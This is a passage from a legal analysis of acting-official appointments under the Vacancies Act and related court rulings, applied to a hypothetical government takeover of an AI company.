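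The appeals courts read the same words differently. The Third Circuit acknowledged that the first-assistant rule, taken alone, does not seem to address timing. But "dies" and "resigns" describe events that happen at one moment, and the Third and Ninth Circuits both read "otherwise unable to perform" the same way. The Ninth Circuit added that succession is automatic, so it must happen when the office falls vacant, which is also when the 210-day clock starts. On the government's theory, Chattah's automatic succession took place 192 days after the vacancy began.

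The Justice Department answers that something can happen automatically more than once. It imagines a biological attack that kills the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and then the deputy who took over. Under its reading, the next official to become first assistant would take charge at once. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading, the post would stay empty until the President chose someone. That delay is a real but modest drawback of the courts' rule, since the President could make the choice with a single order.

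#### What would be left of the other two groups

The courts' stronger argument comes from the rest of section 3345. Congress required people in the other groups to have either Senate confirmation for another office or 90 days in a senior job at the agency, and it let "the President (and only the President)" choose them. If an agency head could name anyone as first assistant after a vacancy, that person could serve without Senate confirmation, time at the agency or the President's involvement, so an Attorney General would have a wider choice than the President.

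The government replies that the other groups would still matter. Many deputies to cabinet secretaries need Senate confirmation themselves, so a new administration cannot simply appoint them. Judge Park counted 22 provisions of this kind. Only an agency head can appoint some other deputies, which does not help when the head's job is vacant. Sometimes a President also wants the deputy to stay as deputy.

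These examples show that the other groups would still have some use, but they do not explain why Congress would set careful conditions that an agency could avoid in most other cases. The Ninth Circuit noted that only two of the more than 200 Senate-confirmed officers at the Justice Department have first assistants who also need confirmation. For many of the rest, the Attorney General designates the first assistant.

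The government's better reply is that the courts' rule is also easy to avoid. An administration that knows an officer is about to leave could install a new first assistant one minute earlier, so that person would be in place when the vacancy arose. A President who planned to fire the company's confirmed Administrator, and had the power to appoint the deputy, could appoint a loyal deputy first and dismiss the Administrator immediately afterward. The Third and Ninth Circuits did not rule on that maneuver. Their rule would restrain a President most when an officer leaves unexpectedly or had already left before the President took office.

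#### The history of the rule

The history favors the appeals courts, though some of it supports the other side. One dispute that led to the 1998 Act was over Bill Lann Lee. The Clinton administration installed him as principal deputy in the Civil Rights Division while the top post was vacant. The acting head then resigned, and Lee took over. Senator Thurmond objected at the time that Lee could not become first assistant after the vacancy. Congress probably would not have responded with a law that allowed the same thing.

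The Senate committee's version of the bill had no provision for senior employees. Some senators worried that after an election, the first assistants would have left along with their bosses and no one would be available to act, so Congress added the senior-employee group. If agency heads could have solved the problem by appointing new first assistants, the addition would have made little sense. The Ninth Circuit relied on this history, and I find it the most persuasive evidence in the case.

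The government points to another change made at about the same stage. The committee's bill referred to the first assistant "of such officer", while the final law refers to the first assistant "to the office". Senator Fred Thompson, the Act's main author, said that this would "depersonalize" the role. But two sentences later he said that the change was not meant to alter court decisions on who counts as a first assistant. The government has also found no example from before 1998 of a first assistant who was appointed after a vacancy arose and then became the acting officer.

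Practice since then has been very different. The Office of Legal Counsel at first thought that a person had to be first assistant when the vacancy occurred, but it changed its position in 2001. GAO, which had told agencies to keep dated proof of each first assistant's designation, followed within months. The Justice Department has since counted 31 of its own acting officials, under administrations of both parties, who became first assistants after the vacancy, and it thinks the true number is higher. At the start of the Biden administration, acting Solicitor General Elizabeth Prelogar and the acting heads of the department's criminal and civil divisions all took their posts this way.

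Nearly everyone accepted this for 25 years, which might normally be strong evidence for it, but *SW General* weakens that argument considerably. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to treat 112 nominations as evidence of what Congress had accepted. It also rejected an assumption behind the Office's 2001 opinion, that part of the nominee bar applied only to first assistants. The Ninth Circuit therefore gave the opinion no weight.

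On balance, the appeals courts' reading seems better because it gives the Act's other limits practical effect. But it is less certain than the Ninth Circuit suggested when it called the text unambiguous. A Supreme Court that focused mainly on the words "to the office" could reject that reading.

#### Where the cases stand

Habba resigned after losing in the Third Circuit. According to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ could soon ask Supreme Court to consider legal battle over*, she vowed in January 2026 to return if a higher court sided with her. The government did not appeal her case further, because New Jersey's judges had since appointed a US attorney.

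The government asked the Supreme Court to review the Nevada case, No. 26-304, on 8 September 2026. A second Department of Justice petition, *United States of America v. Office of the New York State Attorney General*, No. 26-348, raises the same questions. SCOTUSblog's *Justices to consider disputes over transgender servicemembers, E. Jean Carroll’s jury award* (2026) reported that the justices would consider the disputes over acting US attorneys at their private conference on 4 December. The outcome was still unclear on 5 December. If the Court refuses both cases, the appeals court rulings will stand in their own circuits and the question will remain open elsewhere.

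The Ninth and Second Circuits paused their rulings while the government sought review. *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors* (Sheehan, 2026) reported that Chattah was therefore still running the Nevada office on 20 November, almost 14 months after a judge first disqualified her. Trump had nominated George Kelesis for the post in February, but the Senate had not voted on him. The Justice Department says that 14 districts have leaders who became first assistant after the vacancy arose.

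Under the appeals courts' rule, the first Administrator's office at a new AI agency could never have an acting head by automatic succession, because nobody could be the deputy before the agency existed. Under the government's rule, a President with the power to appoint the deputy could immediately put the company's chief executive or a White House adviser in charge. The Nevada case suggests that even if the President were wrong about the law, his choice might run the company for more than a year before the courts settled the question.

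### Acting officials who do not meet the job's requirements

Congress could use the takeover law to require that the Administrator be an expert in machine learning, or have never worked for a rival developer. Those requirements might not apply to an acting Administrator. Section 3345 separately lists who may serve in an acting role, and it does not require them to have the qualifications that another statute sets for the permanent official.

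In 2026 President Trump designated Bill Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence. Pulte had made his career in housing and private investment, and the Senate had confirmed him to run the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Federal law requires anyone "nominated for appointment" as Director of National Intelligence to have extensive national security expertise. The requirement did not apply to Pulte because he was not a nominee, and his confirmation to the housing post was enough to qualify him under the Vacancies Act.

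Congress often attaches qualifications to the nomination or appointment rather than to the work. The law on the Federal Emergency Management Agency, for example, specifies the experience of the people from whom the President must appoint its head. A court that followed such wording would have trouble applying it to an acting official whom the President had not appointed to the office. Exempting acting officials arguably defeats the purpose of the requirement, however. Congress presumably wanted an expert in charge of the intelligence agencies because of what the director does, and an acting director does the same things.

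A law that said no person may "perform the duties" of Administrator without certain qualifications would be harder to avoid. Federal conflict-of-interest rules would still apply, so an acting Administrator could not make decisions about a rival company while holding its shares. But those rules do not require any understanding of the technology. The acting head of an AI company might be someone the Senate had confirmed to regulate mortgages, after a hearing at which no senator had a reason to ask about AI.

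### Passing over the person Congress named

The law on the intelligence director also provides that the principal deputy acts when the director's office is vacant. Many agencies have a succession law like this, and a takeover law might well include a similar provision. It could provide, for instance, that the company's chief operating officer "shall" serve as acting Administrator, though this might not bind the President.

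Leandra English tested this in 2017 at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces consumer law against banks and lenders. The Bureau's director, Richard Cordray, a Democrat, resigned that November and made English deputy director on his last day. Under the law that created the Bureau, the deputy "shall" serve as acting director in the director's "absence or unavailability", so English claimed the job. President Trump chose Mick Mulvaney, the Senate-confirmed White House budget director and a longtime critic of the Bureau, and the following Monday both came to work as acting director.

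English sued, arguing that the Bureau's law was newer and more specific than the Vacancies Act, and that the word "shall" left the President no choice. She also argued that Congress had designed the Bureau to be independent of the White House, so a serving White House official was an especially odd person to run it.

Judge Timothy Kelly refused to remove Mulvaney, first in an emergency ruling that November and then in a fuller opinion in January 2018, *English v. Trump*. Kelly read section 3347's exception for other succession laws to mean that such a law adds a second way to fill a vacancy and leaves the Vacancies Act available. In his reading, the Bureau's law set the default, and the Vacancies Act let the President override it. Both the Bureau's law and the Vacancies Act's first-assistant rule use the word "shall", and everyone agrees that the President can override the first-assistant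 rule. In 1998, the Senate committee had likewise described the Act as an alternative that would remain available for offices with their own succession laws.

English appealed, but after Trump nominated a permanent director, she resigned in July 2018 and dropped the case before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Mulvaney ran the Bureau until December. The decision is therefore only a trial judge's view at a preliminary stage. A 2016 Ninth Circuit ruling supports it, holding that a President could choose between the Vacancies Act and the labor board's own succession law. That case also arose from the designation of Lafe Solomon.

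English's argument from independence deserves more weight than Kelly gave it. If Congress names a stand-in to keep the President's staff away from an agency, letting the President choose his own budget director instead defeats that purpose. But the text of the statute has to decide the question, and the Bureau's law did not mention the Vacancies Act. A takeover law that merely named the chief operating officer as acting Administrator would have the same weakness. The President could leave that person in charge or immediately replace them with any Senate-confirmed official he trusted.

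## Counting how long an acting head may stay

Section 3346 of the U.S. Code, *Time limitation*, would limit an acting Administrator to 210 days, but the President could extend that period considerably by sending nominations to the Senate, even if the Senate never confirmed anyone. The dates below assume that the Vacancies Act covers the Administrator's office even though nobody has held it, and that the vacancy began when the takeover law created the office on 1 March 2027.

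### The first 210 days

If the President nominates no one, an acting official may serve for at most 210 days "beginning on the date the vacancy occurs". Since 1 March is day 1, day 210 is 26 September 2027.

The 210-day limit runs from the start of the vacancy, so it does not restart when one acting official replaces another. Suppose the post falls vacant on 1 March and an under secretary of commerce runs the company from that day until stepping down on 31 July, after 153 days. The replacement gets the remaining 57 days. If the President had left the post empty until August, those 153 days would still have counted. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have confirmed that a vacancy begins when the Senate-confirmed officer leaves, and that an acting official's resignation does not start a new one.

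Some smaller rules in the Act can move the deadline. If the last day falls when the Senate is not in session, the deadline moves to the second day that the Senate is back in session and receiving nominations. The acting Administrator's last day, 26 September 2027, is a Sunday, so it would move to 28 September if the Senate sat and received nominations on the Monday and Tuesday. A deadline in the middle of a long recess could move by weeks. If an office falls vacant after Congress has formally ended its session, the count starts only when the Senate reconvenes. The calculations below ignore these adjustments.

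An acting official filling in because of sickness has no time limit. If a confirmed Administrator became too ill to work, an acting Administrator could run the company for as long as the illness lasted.

### How nominations extend the time

An acting official may serve while the President's first nomination for the office is pending in the Senate. Because of the nominee bar, the acting official will usually be someone other than the nominee. If the Senate rejects or returns the nomination, or the President withdraws it, the acting official may continue for up to 210 more days. A second nomination allows acting service on the same terms. GAO explains that a third nomination allows no further acting service, so the office must then stay vacant until the Senate confirms someone.

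The longest unbroken period of acting service is therefore:

*T = w₁ + p₁ + w₂ + p₂ + 210*

Here *w₁* is the number of days before the first nomination, and *w₂* is the number between its failure and the second nomination. Neither can exceed 210 without leaving a gap. The two nominations are pending for *p₁* and *p₂* days. If the President waits as long as possible each time, the total is 630 + *p₁* + *p₂* days.

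If the Senate held each nomination for 200 days, the total would be 1,030 days:

| Stage | Days | Last day |
|---|---:|---|
| Before the first nomination | 210 | 26 September 2027 |
| First nomination pending | 200 | 13 April 2028 |
| After the first nomination fails | 210 | 9 November 2028 |
| Second nomination pending | 200 | 28 May 2029 |
| After the second nomination fails | 210 | 24 December 2029 |

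A President could keep an acting Administrator longer by nominating slowly. If the President nominated someone on 1 March, and someone else as soon as that nomination failed, the total would fall to 610 days. Waiting until the deadline for each nomination adds 420 days. The Act discourages Presidents from missing a deadline but gives them little reason to nominate earlier.

The Senate's only quick way to remove an acting Administrator is to confirm someone else. The acting official may stay while a nomination is pending, and for a new 210-day period if the Senate rejects the nominee or the President withdraws the nomination. Senators who disliked both the nominee and the acting Administrator would need other leverage, such as the company's budget.

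Two spending laws add a limited restriction on pay. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government may not pay someone to fill a post after the Senate has rejected that person for it, or pay an acting official whose second nomination to the post has been withdrawn or returned. These rules could affect a Senate-confirmed deputy who was both acting Administrator and the nominee, but not an acting Administrator whom the President had never nominated for the job.

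### A late nomination revives acting service

If the President missed the September deadline and made a first nomination on 1 December 2027, nobody could lawfully serve as acting Administrator for the 65 days from 27 September to 30 November.

If this were a lower office, the agency head could perform its exclusive duties during the gap, meaning the duties that the law assigns to that officer alone. But the Administrator is the agency head, and the Partnership for Public Service points out that the Act does not provide for a gap in that position. The Senate committee that wrote the bill left this out because it expected Presidents always to nominate agency heads in time. Any decision that only the Administrator could make would have to wait until December.

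The President's nomination on 1 December would make acting service lawful again, and the official who had stepped down in September could return. Six federal appeals courts have accepted this rule in cases about Nancy Berryhill, a deputy commissioner at the Social Security Administration.

Berryhill became acting Commissioner on the day of President Trump's first inauguration in 2017. She served for about 14 months, until GAO reported that she had passed the limit, then returned to her old job. About a month later Trump nominated Andrew Saul as Commissioner, and Berryhill became acting Commissioner again. During this second period she approved the appointments of the agency's administrative law judges, who decide claims for disability benefits. The Supreme Court had just held that similar judges at another agency were officers under the Appointments Clause, and Berryhill's agency wanted to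 make sure its own judges were validly appointed.

One of those judges denied Rachael Gorecki's claim for benefits. Gorecki argued that the judge had no valid appointment because Berryhill had returned unlawfully. Writing for the Eleventh Circuit in *Gorecki v. Commissioner, Social Security Administration*, Judge Newsom (2025) rejected the argument, as five other appeals courts had already done.

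Gorecki thought that a nomination only pauses the 210-day clock, so the President must submit one before the 210 days end. Newsom disagreed because section 3346 lists the 210 days and the period of a pending nomination as separate options joined by "or", and the second option has its own start and end dates. Congress also used the words "continue to serve", which suggest unbroken service, for the period after a nomination fails but not for the period when a first nomination is pending.

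Gorecki also relied on the section's opening words, which refer to "the person serving as an acting officer". Berryhill was not serving when Trump nominated Saul. Newsom thought these words merely identified officials acting under the Vacancies Act rather than another law. In *SW General*, the Supreme Court had said that a nomination "tolls", or pauses, the time limit, but Newsom treated this as a passing description of most cases.

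Finally, Gorecki argued that Congress wanted prompt nominations, and that letting Berryhill return removed the pressure on the President to make them. Newsom replied that the President still faces a penalty, because the office stays empty until he nominates someone. That is true, but the penalty matters less the more the agency can do without an acting head. If the company's managers could keep training and selling models during the gap, a President might not mind the vacancy much.

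The rule for a late second nomination is a little less secure. The Office of Legal Counsel thinks such a nomination also revives acting service, and section 3346 does refer to "a first or second nomination". But Saul's was a first nomination, and the separate provision on second nominations uses the phrase "continue to serve". A challenger could use Newsom's reasoning against an acting Administrator who returned after a gap between the two nominations.

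A gap also does not reduce the time that remains. Section 3346 sets no deadline for the first nomination, so the President could leave the office empty for a year, nominate someone, and still have all the later periods available.

### The extra time around an inauguration

Section 3349a gives new Presidents more time for any office that is vacant at some point in the 60 days beginning on inauguration day. The 210-day period begins 90 days after inauguration day if the office is already vacant then, or 90 days after the vacancy occurs if it falls vacant later in the 60 days. An acting official can also serve during those 90 days, so the first period lasts about 300 days. The longest unbroken run of acting service then becomes 720 days plus the time both nominations are pending.

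GAO and the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) have differed by a day on when this period ends. For an office that is vacant on 20 January of a non-leap year, OLC allows acting service through 16 November. In 2016 GAO used the same date, but in 2022 it used 15 November. The difference would matter only if an acting official signed something important on 16 November.

Section 3349a applies whenever someone who was not President the day before takes the oath of office, so a re-elected President would get no extra time, but a Vice President who took over in the middle of a term would. If that happened on 1 June 2027, the deadline for an acting Administrator with no nomination pending would move from 26 September 2027 to late March 2028.

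### Does a new President get two new nominations?

The 1,030-day example runs past 20 January 2029, when a new President is due to take office. By then the old President would have made both nominations. GAO and the Office of Legal Counsel agree that the new President could have an acting head for about 300 days from inauguration day, but they disagree about whether the new President's own nominations would allow more time.

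The dispute arose over the Pentagon's inspector general. The last confirmed one had resigned in January 2016. President Obama nominated Glenn Fine twice, and President Trump then nominated Jason Abend twice, but none of the four nominations succeeded. On 6 April 2020, the day he first nominated Abend, Trump made Sean O'Donnell the acting inspector general. O'Donnell was still acting when President Biden nominated Robert Storch on 15 November 2021.

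GAO's *Department of Defense, Office of Inspector General* (2022) concluded that O'Donnell had served unlawfully for most of that time. The Act allows acting service during only the first two nominations for a vacancy, and Obama had already made two, so Trump's nomination could not authorize acting service in 2020. O'Donnell's service became lawful when Biden took office and a new 300-day period began, but it became unlawful again after 15 November 2021. Storch's nomination made no difference because it was the fifth for the same vacancy.

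GAO relied mainly on the wording of section 3349a, which moves the start of "the 210-day period" and does not mention nominations. Congress could have restarted the count of nominations too, but did not. GAO acknowledged that earlier Presidents' failed nominations could put a new President at a disadvantage, but thought this could not override the text.

The Office of Legal Counsel reached the opposite conclusion four months later, in the Department of Justice's *Federal Vacancies Reform Act’s Application to a Vacancy for Which Prior Presidents* (2022). It argued that GAO was not following the literal text either. Read literally, section 3349a moves one start date and leaves in place the ban on acting service after two failed nominations. A President who inherited such a vacancy would get no extra time, a result GAO avoided by allowing the 300 days. In the Office's view, if section 3349a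 lifts the ban for that period, it should lift it for the whole sequence of periods, because Congress designed them to work together.

The Office also pointed to what Congress wanted. Senator Byrd said in 1998 that a new President would have up to 300 days "to forward nominations to the Senate". Under GAO's reading, a President who inherited two failed nominations would need the Senate to confirm someone within that time to avoid a gap. Incoming officials would also have to check the nomination history of every vacant post, sometimes going back several administrations.

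Past practice supports the Office. Law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell told Federal News Network that she and most other commentators had assumed that everything restarts with a new administration, and that past administrations had acted on that assumption. But GAO reaffirmed its decision in 2023 and later applied it to an assistant secretary's post at the Agriculture Department for which Trump and Biden had each made two unsuccessful nominations.

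GAO's reading seems to fit the text slightly better. Section 3346 refers to a first or second nomination "for the office", which suggests that the count of nominations belongs to the office and continues when the President changes. The Berryhill rulings also weaken the Office's strongest argument. If the 210-day period and the nomination periods are independent, as the appeals courts held, Congress could sensibly have renewed one without the other. But the Office's account of Congress's purpose is more convincing, and a court might well give that more weight. The Congressional Research Service describes the disagreement without citing any court decision that resolves it.

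The two readings would lead to very different results for the seized company. The second nomination in the table probably would not last until May 2029. The Senate would probably return it in January 2029, at the start of a new Congress, as it did with Fine's first nomination on 3 January 2017 and Abend's first on 3 January 2021. Under GAO's reading, the new President could then keep an acting Administrator until 15 November 2029. After that, the office would have to stay empty until the Senate confirmed someone.

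Under the Office's reading, the new President could make two more nominations. If he waited as long as possible before each one and the Senate held each for 200 days, acting officials could run the company until mid-February 2032, almost five years after the seizure, without anyone exceeding a time limit and without the Senate ever confirming an Administrator.

The Office's opinion does not settle whether a predecessor's nomination still pending 90 days after the inauguration (20 April 2029 in this example) would count as one of the new President's two nominations. A cautious President could avoid the problem by withdrawing the nomination before then, as Biden did with Abend's second nomination on 4 February 2021.

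Agencies would probably follow the Office, which does not regard GAO's decisions as binding on the executive branch. An acting Administrator would therefore probably stay after 15 November 2029 if the new President had sent the Senate a nomination by then, unless someone with standing to sue persuaded a court that GAO was right.

### How a succession law can remove the limit

A takeover law could make all these calculations irrelevant by including its own succession rule with no fixed time limit, like those in some existing laws.

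The Labor Department has such a law. When the Secretary of Labor dies, resigns or is fired, the Deputy Secretary "shall" perform the Secretary's duties "until a successor is appointed". Martin Walsh resigned as Secretary on 11 March 2023, and Julie Su, whom the Senate had confirmed as deputy in 2021, took over. President Biden nominated her for the permanent job three days later. GAO's *Secretary of Labor* record shows that he nominated her twice and neither nomination succeeded.

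Colby (2023) reported in July that House Republicans had introduced a bill that would have applied the Vacancies Act's time limits, set out in section 3346, to the Labor Department's succession law. GAO's *U.S. Department of Labor* (2023) concluded in September that the existing law had no such limits. Su was acting under that law, so section 3346 did not apply, and Su could stay until the Senate confirmed a Secretary.

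Two trial courts agreed. In one case, the Labor Department had sued Coway USA, a home appliance company, over wages, and Coway argued that Su had been acting secretary too long to bring the case. Bloomberg Law's *Acting Labor Secretary Su Cleared to Sue Coway in Wage Case* (2024) reports that a federal judge in California rejected the argument in December 2024, almost 21 months after Su took over. The judge held that Su's authority under the Labor Department's statute did not depend on the Vacancies Act.

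The second case involved a rule on minimum pay for workers on federal construction projects. Law360's *Associated Builders and Contractors of Southeast Texas, Inc. et al v. Secretary* case page shows that two trade associations sued over the rule and part of the case survived a March 2025 ruling. But the Texas court rejected their challenge to Su's authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court held that the succession law allowed service beyond 210 days and rejected a constitutional objection.

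Su's case clarifies the law better than it shows how much extra time a succession law can give. GAO agreed with the Labor Department that Su could also have served under the Vacancies Act while the first nomination was pending, because the Senate had confirmed Su as deputy. With two nominations, section 3346 might have allowed most or all of the same service. If Biden had never nominated anyone, the Vacancies Act would have required Su to stop after 210 days, while the Labor Department's succession law would still have set no deadline.

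In April 2026, a deputy secretary again became the department's acting head when Keith Sonderling replaced Lori Chavez-DeRemer (Purifoy, 2026, *Punching In*). If Sonderling relied on the same statute, the 210-day limit did not apply to him either.

Some succession laws limit how long an acting official may serve. The law on inspectors general keeps the time limits in section 3346. The law on the labor board's general counsel is stricter, allowing only 40 days of acting service while Congress is in session unless the President has sent a nomination to the Senate.

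If drafters copied the Labor Department's wording into a takeover law, a deputy Administrator could run the company indefinitely without the President nominating anyone. The President might also be able to use the Vacancies Act first and the takeover law second. He could pass over the deputy, as Trump did at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and put a trusted official from another agency in charge for the Vacancies Act's full 210 days. The deputy could then serve under the takeover law with no deadline.

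## Running the company by delegation, without the acting title

If the President nominates no one, nobody may serve as acting Administrator after 26 September 2027. But on 25 September the acting Administrator could sign an order assigning the Administrator's duties to the company's chief executive, who by then would be a federal employee. The company's staff might not notice the change, because the chief executive would run the company from the following week without using the acting title.

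Agencies often delegate a vacant office's duties when the Vacancies Act leaves them with nobody who may serve as the acting official. The person in charge usually takes a title such as "senior official performing the duties of the Administrator". The executive branch regards that person as an ordinary subordinate with a long list of assigned duties. Section 3346 limits only the service of an "acting officer", so on this view its time limits would not apply, and neither would the Act's list of eligible people or its nominee bar. Government lawyers told the Third Circuit in the New Jersey US attorney case that an official could use delegated powers with no time limit.

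### The exclusivity rule and exclusive duties

The exclusivity rule in section 3347 has exceptions for recess appointments and for succession laws that expressly provide for acting service in a particular office, such as the Labor Department's. Under section 3347(b), a statute giving an agency head general authority to delegate or reassign duties does not count as such a law. According to the Congressional Research Service, this probably rules out the Attorney General's general power to delegate, on which the Justice Department had based its old theory.

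When an office below the agency head has no lawful acting official, section 3348 lets only the agency head perform a "function or duty" of that office. The section defines that phrase to cover only duties that a statute or regulation requires the officer "(and only that officer)" to perform, so anyone with a valid delegation can do the rest of the job.

An exclusive duty created by regulation counts if the regulation was in effect at any time in the 180 days before the vacancy. GAO, relying on the legislative history, has explained that Congress added this look-back to stop agencies from reissuing their regulations after an officer left to strip the office of its exclusive duties. If a confirmed Administrator resigned and the agency rewrote its rules a week later, the old exclusive duties would remain exclusive.

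The look-back covers the 180 days before 1 March 2027, when the new agency had no regulations. Only a statute could therefore create an exclusive duty under section 3348 until the Senate had confirmed a first Administrator and that person had left. If the acting Administrator issued a rule in June 2027 reserving every decision to share model weights for the Administrator, the rule would not create an exclusive duty, because it came after the vacancy began.

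### Two readings of "only that officer"

Congress usually writes that "the Administrator shall" do something, and elsewhere in the same law it lets the Administrator delegate. It seldom writes that only one officer may do it, and courts disagree about whether such a duty is exclusive.

On the narrow reading, a duty is exclusive only if the officer may not delegate it. The executive branch, GAO and some courts take this view. The Third Circuit adopted it in 2022 in a case about a firearms rule that an acting Attorney General had issued and a confirmed one later approved. The Attorney General could have delegated the power to make the rule, so the court held that section 3348 did not prevent the later approval.

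This reading fits the statutory text well, since a statute that lets an officer delegate a task does not require that officer alone to perform it. But nearly every agency head has a general power to delegate, so very few duties remain exclusive. One federal appeals court that adopted this narrow reading conceded that it made the Act's scope "vanishingly small". The reading also gives the 180-day look-back little effect, because an agency that assigns a duty by regulation can usually allow the officer to delegate it. Under this reading, a duty falls outside section 3348 whenever someone could have delegated it, even if nobody did so properly.

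Some trial courts prefer a broader reading, under which a duty is exclusive if a statute or regulation assigns it to only one office. One of these courts held that a regulation naming a single officer was enough, and saw no reason to consult a separate statute on whether the officer could have delegated the task. Another court pointed out that section 3347 does not treat general delegation statutes as a way around the Act, so Congress is unlikely to have let the same statutes disable the Act's penalties in the next section.

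The broader reading gives the Act real force, but it gives the word "only" less effect, because almost any duty Congress assigns to a named officer would qualify. It could also stop an agency from functioning. If the takeover law assigned most of its powers to "the Administrator" and nobody could lawfully act as Administrator, nobody could use those powers.

The narrow reading probably fits section 3348's text better, and the appeals courts have mostly followed it. They disagree about whether the same definition also limits section 3347.

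### Can one person receive all of an office's powers?

The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, upheld this kind of delegation in *Arthrex v. Smith & Nephew* (2022). A 2021 Supreme Court ruling on patent judges, in a case involving Arthrex, had allowed the company to request review by the director of the patent office. But both the director and deputy director posts were vacant, so the request went to the Commissioner for Patents, who had not been confirmed by the Senate. The Commissioner held all of the director's "non-exclusive" duties by delegation and denied the request.

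Arthrex argued that section 3347 barred the arrangement. The Federal Circuit applied the definition in section 3348 to the whole Act and concluded that the Act restricts only duties that an officer cannot delegate. The decision whether to grant a rehearing could be delegated, so the Commissioner's decision stood. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

The Third Circuit refused to follow *Arthrex* in December 2025. Attorney General Bondi had given Alina Habba every power of New Jersey's US attorney in case Habba was not lawfully the acting US attorney. The court noted that the definition in section 3348 applies only "in this section". Section 3347 has no such definition, and the court read "acting official" there to mean anyone who performs the functions and duties of the office, whatever their title. The government's lawyers had conceded that they knew of no power of a US attorney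 that the Attorney General could not delegate, so on their theory the Act would only stop Habba from using the word "acting".

The Ninth Circuit ruled the same way on Sigal Chattah's powers in Nevada, as did the Second Circuit on a prosecutor's powers in New York. Both acknowledged disagreeing with the Federal Circuit. The Second, Third and Ninth Circuits all rejected the transfer of an entire office to one person. But the Ninth Circuit accepted that an Attorney General may assign "certain functions and duties" of a vacant office, and the Third Circuit left open whether spreading the powers among several people would be lawful.

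#### The government's reply

The Department of Justice argues in its *United States v. Jackson* petition that section 3347 regulates who may be an "acting official", which is different from doing delegated work. An acting official occupies the office and can perform even the duties that cannot be delegated. For example, the head of the Civil Rights Division must certify certain prosecutions unless a more senior official does so, and the law forbids delegating that task. An acting head can sign the certificate, but a deputy with delegated powers cannot. The department also accepts that an acting agency head can appoint inferior officers, but someone using a head's delegated powers cannot.

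Agencies under administrations of both parties have relied on the distinction. Steven Bradbury led the Office of Legal Counsel for 25 months under President George W. Bush as its principal deputy, and GAO approved the arrangement in 2008. Brian Boynton led the Justice Department's Civil Division throughout the Biden administration, for much of that time without the acting title.

Of the government's examples, the Deputy Attorney General is the most awkward for the appeals courts. Since 1985 a standing order has given the deputy almost all of the Attorney General's powers, including power over every US attorney's office. Nobody thinks this makes the deputy an unlawful acting US attorney wherever that post is empty. A court could answer that the order was not written to fill a vacancy and that the Senate confirmed the deputy to a more senior job. But this answer depends on the purpose of a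 delegation, which section 3347 does not mention.

The petition also argues that the courts have left the limit on delegation unclear. In its view, the limit means little if an Attorney General can delegate everything except one trivial power, such as enforcing a federal law on dentures, and if the exceptions must be larger, agencies have to guess how large. After Habba lost, the Justice Department divided the New Jersey office among three people, and in 2026 a trial judge held that this also violated the Act.

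The appeals courts still have the better argument about section 3347(b). Congress wrote it in 1998 to end the practice of filling vacant offices through general delegation powers. If the government is right, the provision does little more than stop agency heads from giving someone a title, at least when all of an office's duties can be delegated. The government's complaint that the line is unclear is stronger, and the Supreme Court may have to draw a clear one if it takes the case.

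### Kari Lake at the US Agency for Global Media

The Lake case is closer to the seized company's situation than the US attorney cases are, because it concerns a whole agency, the US Agency for Global Media, under a single Senate-confirmed head. The agency oversees Voice of America and other government-funded broadcasters. In December 2024 President-elect Trump announced that Kari Lake would direct Voice of America. But a new director needed the approval of an advisory board, and Trump removed six of its seven members after taking office, so the board could not vote.

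Lake took control of the parent agency instead. Its chief executive, Amanda Bennett, resigned on 20 January 2025, and Victor Morales became acting chief executive. Lake joined as a senior adviser on 27 February. A week later Morales signed an order delegating to Lake all but three of the 22 sets of powers that the statute gives the chief executive. He kept responsibility for the annual reports to Congress, reports to Congress on biased content, and approving expenses for staff in the Northern Mariana Islands. Lake later testified that she had exercised "95 percent" of the chief executive's duties.

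Lake cancelled a lease on new offices, oversaw the end of television broadcasting and, in June, signed layoff notices for 639 employees after Morales refused to. The agency withdrew those notices because of errors. Lake became deputy chief executive in July and claimed the title of acting chief executive from 31 July. On 29 August Lake sent new layoff notices to 532 people. Employees and a union had already sued the agency, and on 17 November they asked the court to rule on Lake's authority. Lake gave up the acting title two days later.

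In March 2026, Judge Royce Lamberth of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Lake in *Widakuswara v. Lake*. Lake had joined the agency only after Bennett resigned and held no Senate-confirmed office, so she did not qualify under any of the Act's three routes to acting service.

Lamberth rejected the delegations for two reasons. First, the statute that Lake's lawyers cited lets the Secretary of State delegate powers and does not mention the agency's chief executive. Second, even if the statute had allowed Morales to delegate, section 3347(b) would have barred him from using it to make Lake the chief executive "in all but name".

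The second reason extends the appeals court rulings in two ways. Lamberth applied the rule to a delegation of most of an office's powers, while the appeals courts had considered transfers of all of them. He also applied it even though Morales appeared to him to be a lawful acting head. If an under secretary of commerce became acting Administrator part-time and delegated nearly all of the office's powers to the seized company's chief executive, *Widakuswara* suggests that the order would be unlawful even during the first 210 days. The ruling is a weaker precedent on this point, because the lack of any delegation statute was enough to decide the issue.

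Lamberth held that Lake's actions as acting chief executive had no force or effect and that the agency could not approve them afterwards. The 532 layoff notices date from that period. Other courts might not go as far, because section 3348 voids only the performance of exclusive duties, and on the narrow reading layoffs are usually not exclusive, since an agency head can delegate them. But if Lamberth's first reason is right and no statute let the chief executive delegate these powers, they were arguably exclusive on either reading.

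By 25 March the government had appeals pending in this case and a related one, and had asked for emergency stays, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Abramowitz v. Lake* (2026) order. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled on Lake's authority to run the agency. In November it held, on a separate question, that officials could not fire Voice of America's director, Michael Abramowitz, without the advisory board's approval (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules*, 2026).

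### FEMA and the Centers for Disease Control

GAO continues to accept delegation. *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), which GAO issued on 28 May, concerns the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of that department. FEMA's Administrator and deputy both resigned on 20 January 2025, and the President named no acting head. A departmental order made the most senior person on a list of five officials the "senior official performing the duties of the Administrator", but barred that person from using the acting title or performing the Administrator's exclusive duties.

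Cameron Hamilton took the role in January 2025, and David Richardson replaced him in May. GAO concluded that neither man had violated the Vacancies Act, because the Act governs acting service and neither had been appointed acting Administrator. At least two more people held the same title after them. By May 2026, FEMA had gone almost 16 months without a confirmed Administrator. The period in which someone could have served as acting Administrator without a nomination had ended the previous November, with no visible effect on how FEMA was run.

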